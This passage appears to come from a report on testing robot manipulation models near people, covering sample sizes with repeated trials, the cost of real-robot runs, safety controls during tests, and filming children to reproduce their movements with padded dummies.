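where m is the number of trials per person and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how similar one person's trials are to each other. If ρ is 0.2, 20 people with 20 trials each provide as much information as about 83 independent trials. A hundred people with four trials each provide as much as 250, for the same total of 400. Recruiting more people is therefore better than repeating the test with the same few, and it also gives more first attempts.

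*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers test them, states that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs. Testing five departures separately would take at least 500 runs for each version of the robot. A company would have to repeat at least some of those runs after retraining the model or changing the computer.

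Such a test also has to protect people from the failures it is meant to reveal. The robot would need limits on its speed and force, a separate safety controller and someone ready to stop it, and it would handle only blunt objects. The safety controller can hide the model's errors, so the researchers should record every time it slows or stops the arm. A detailed safety briefing would also change how people behave. One compromise is to explain the risks and how to stop the robot, but not the rhythm of the task.

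Researchers would learn little about children from tests with adults, and they could not ethically expose children to a robot that might hit them. Instead, they could film children near a stationary robot and reproduce their movements with a padded dummy, much as car testers do with pedestrians. *HUI360* shows that recording unscripted behaviour is practical, with footage of people around a mobile robot in several environments, filmed on multiple days over three months. A dummy can show whether the robot's arm stops in time, but it cannot react to the arm as a child would.
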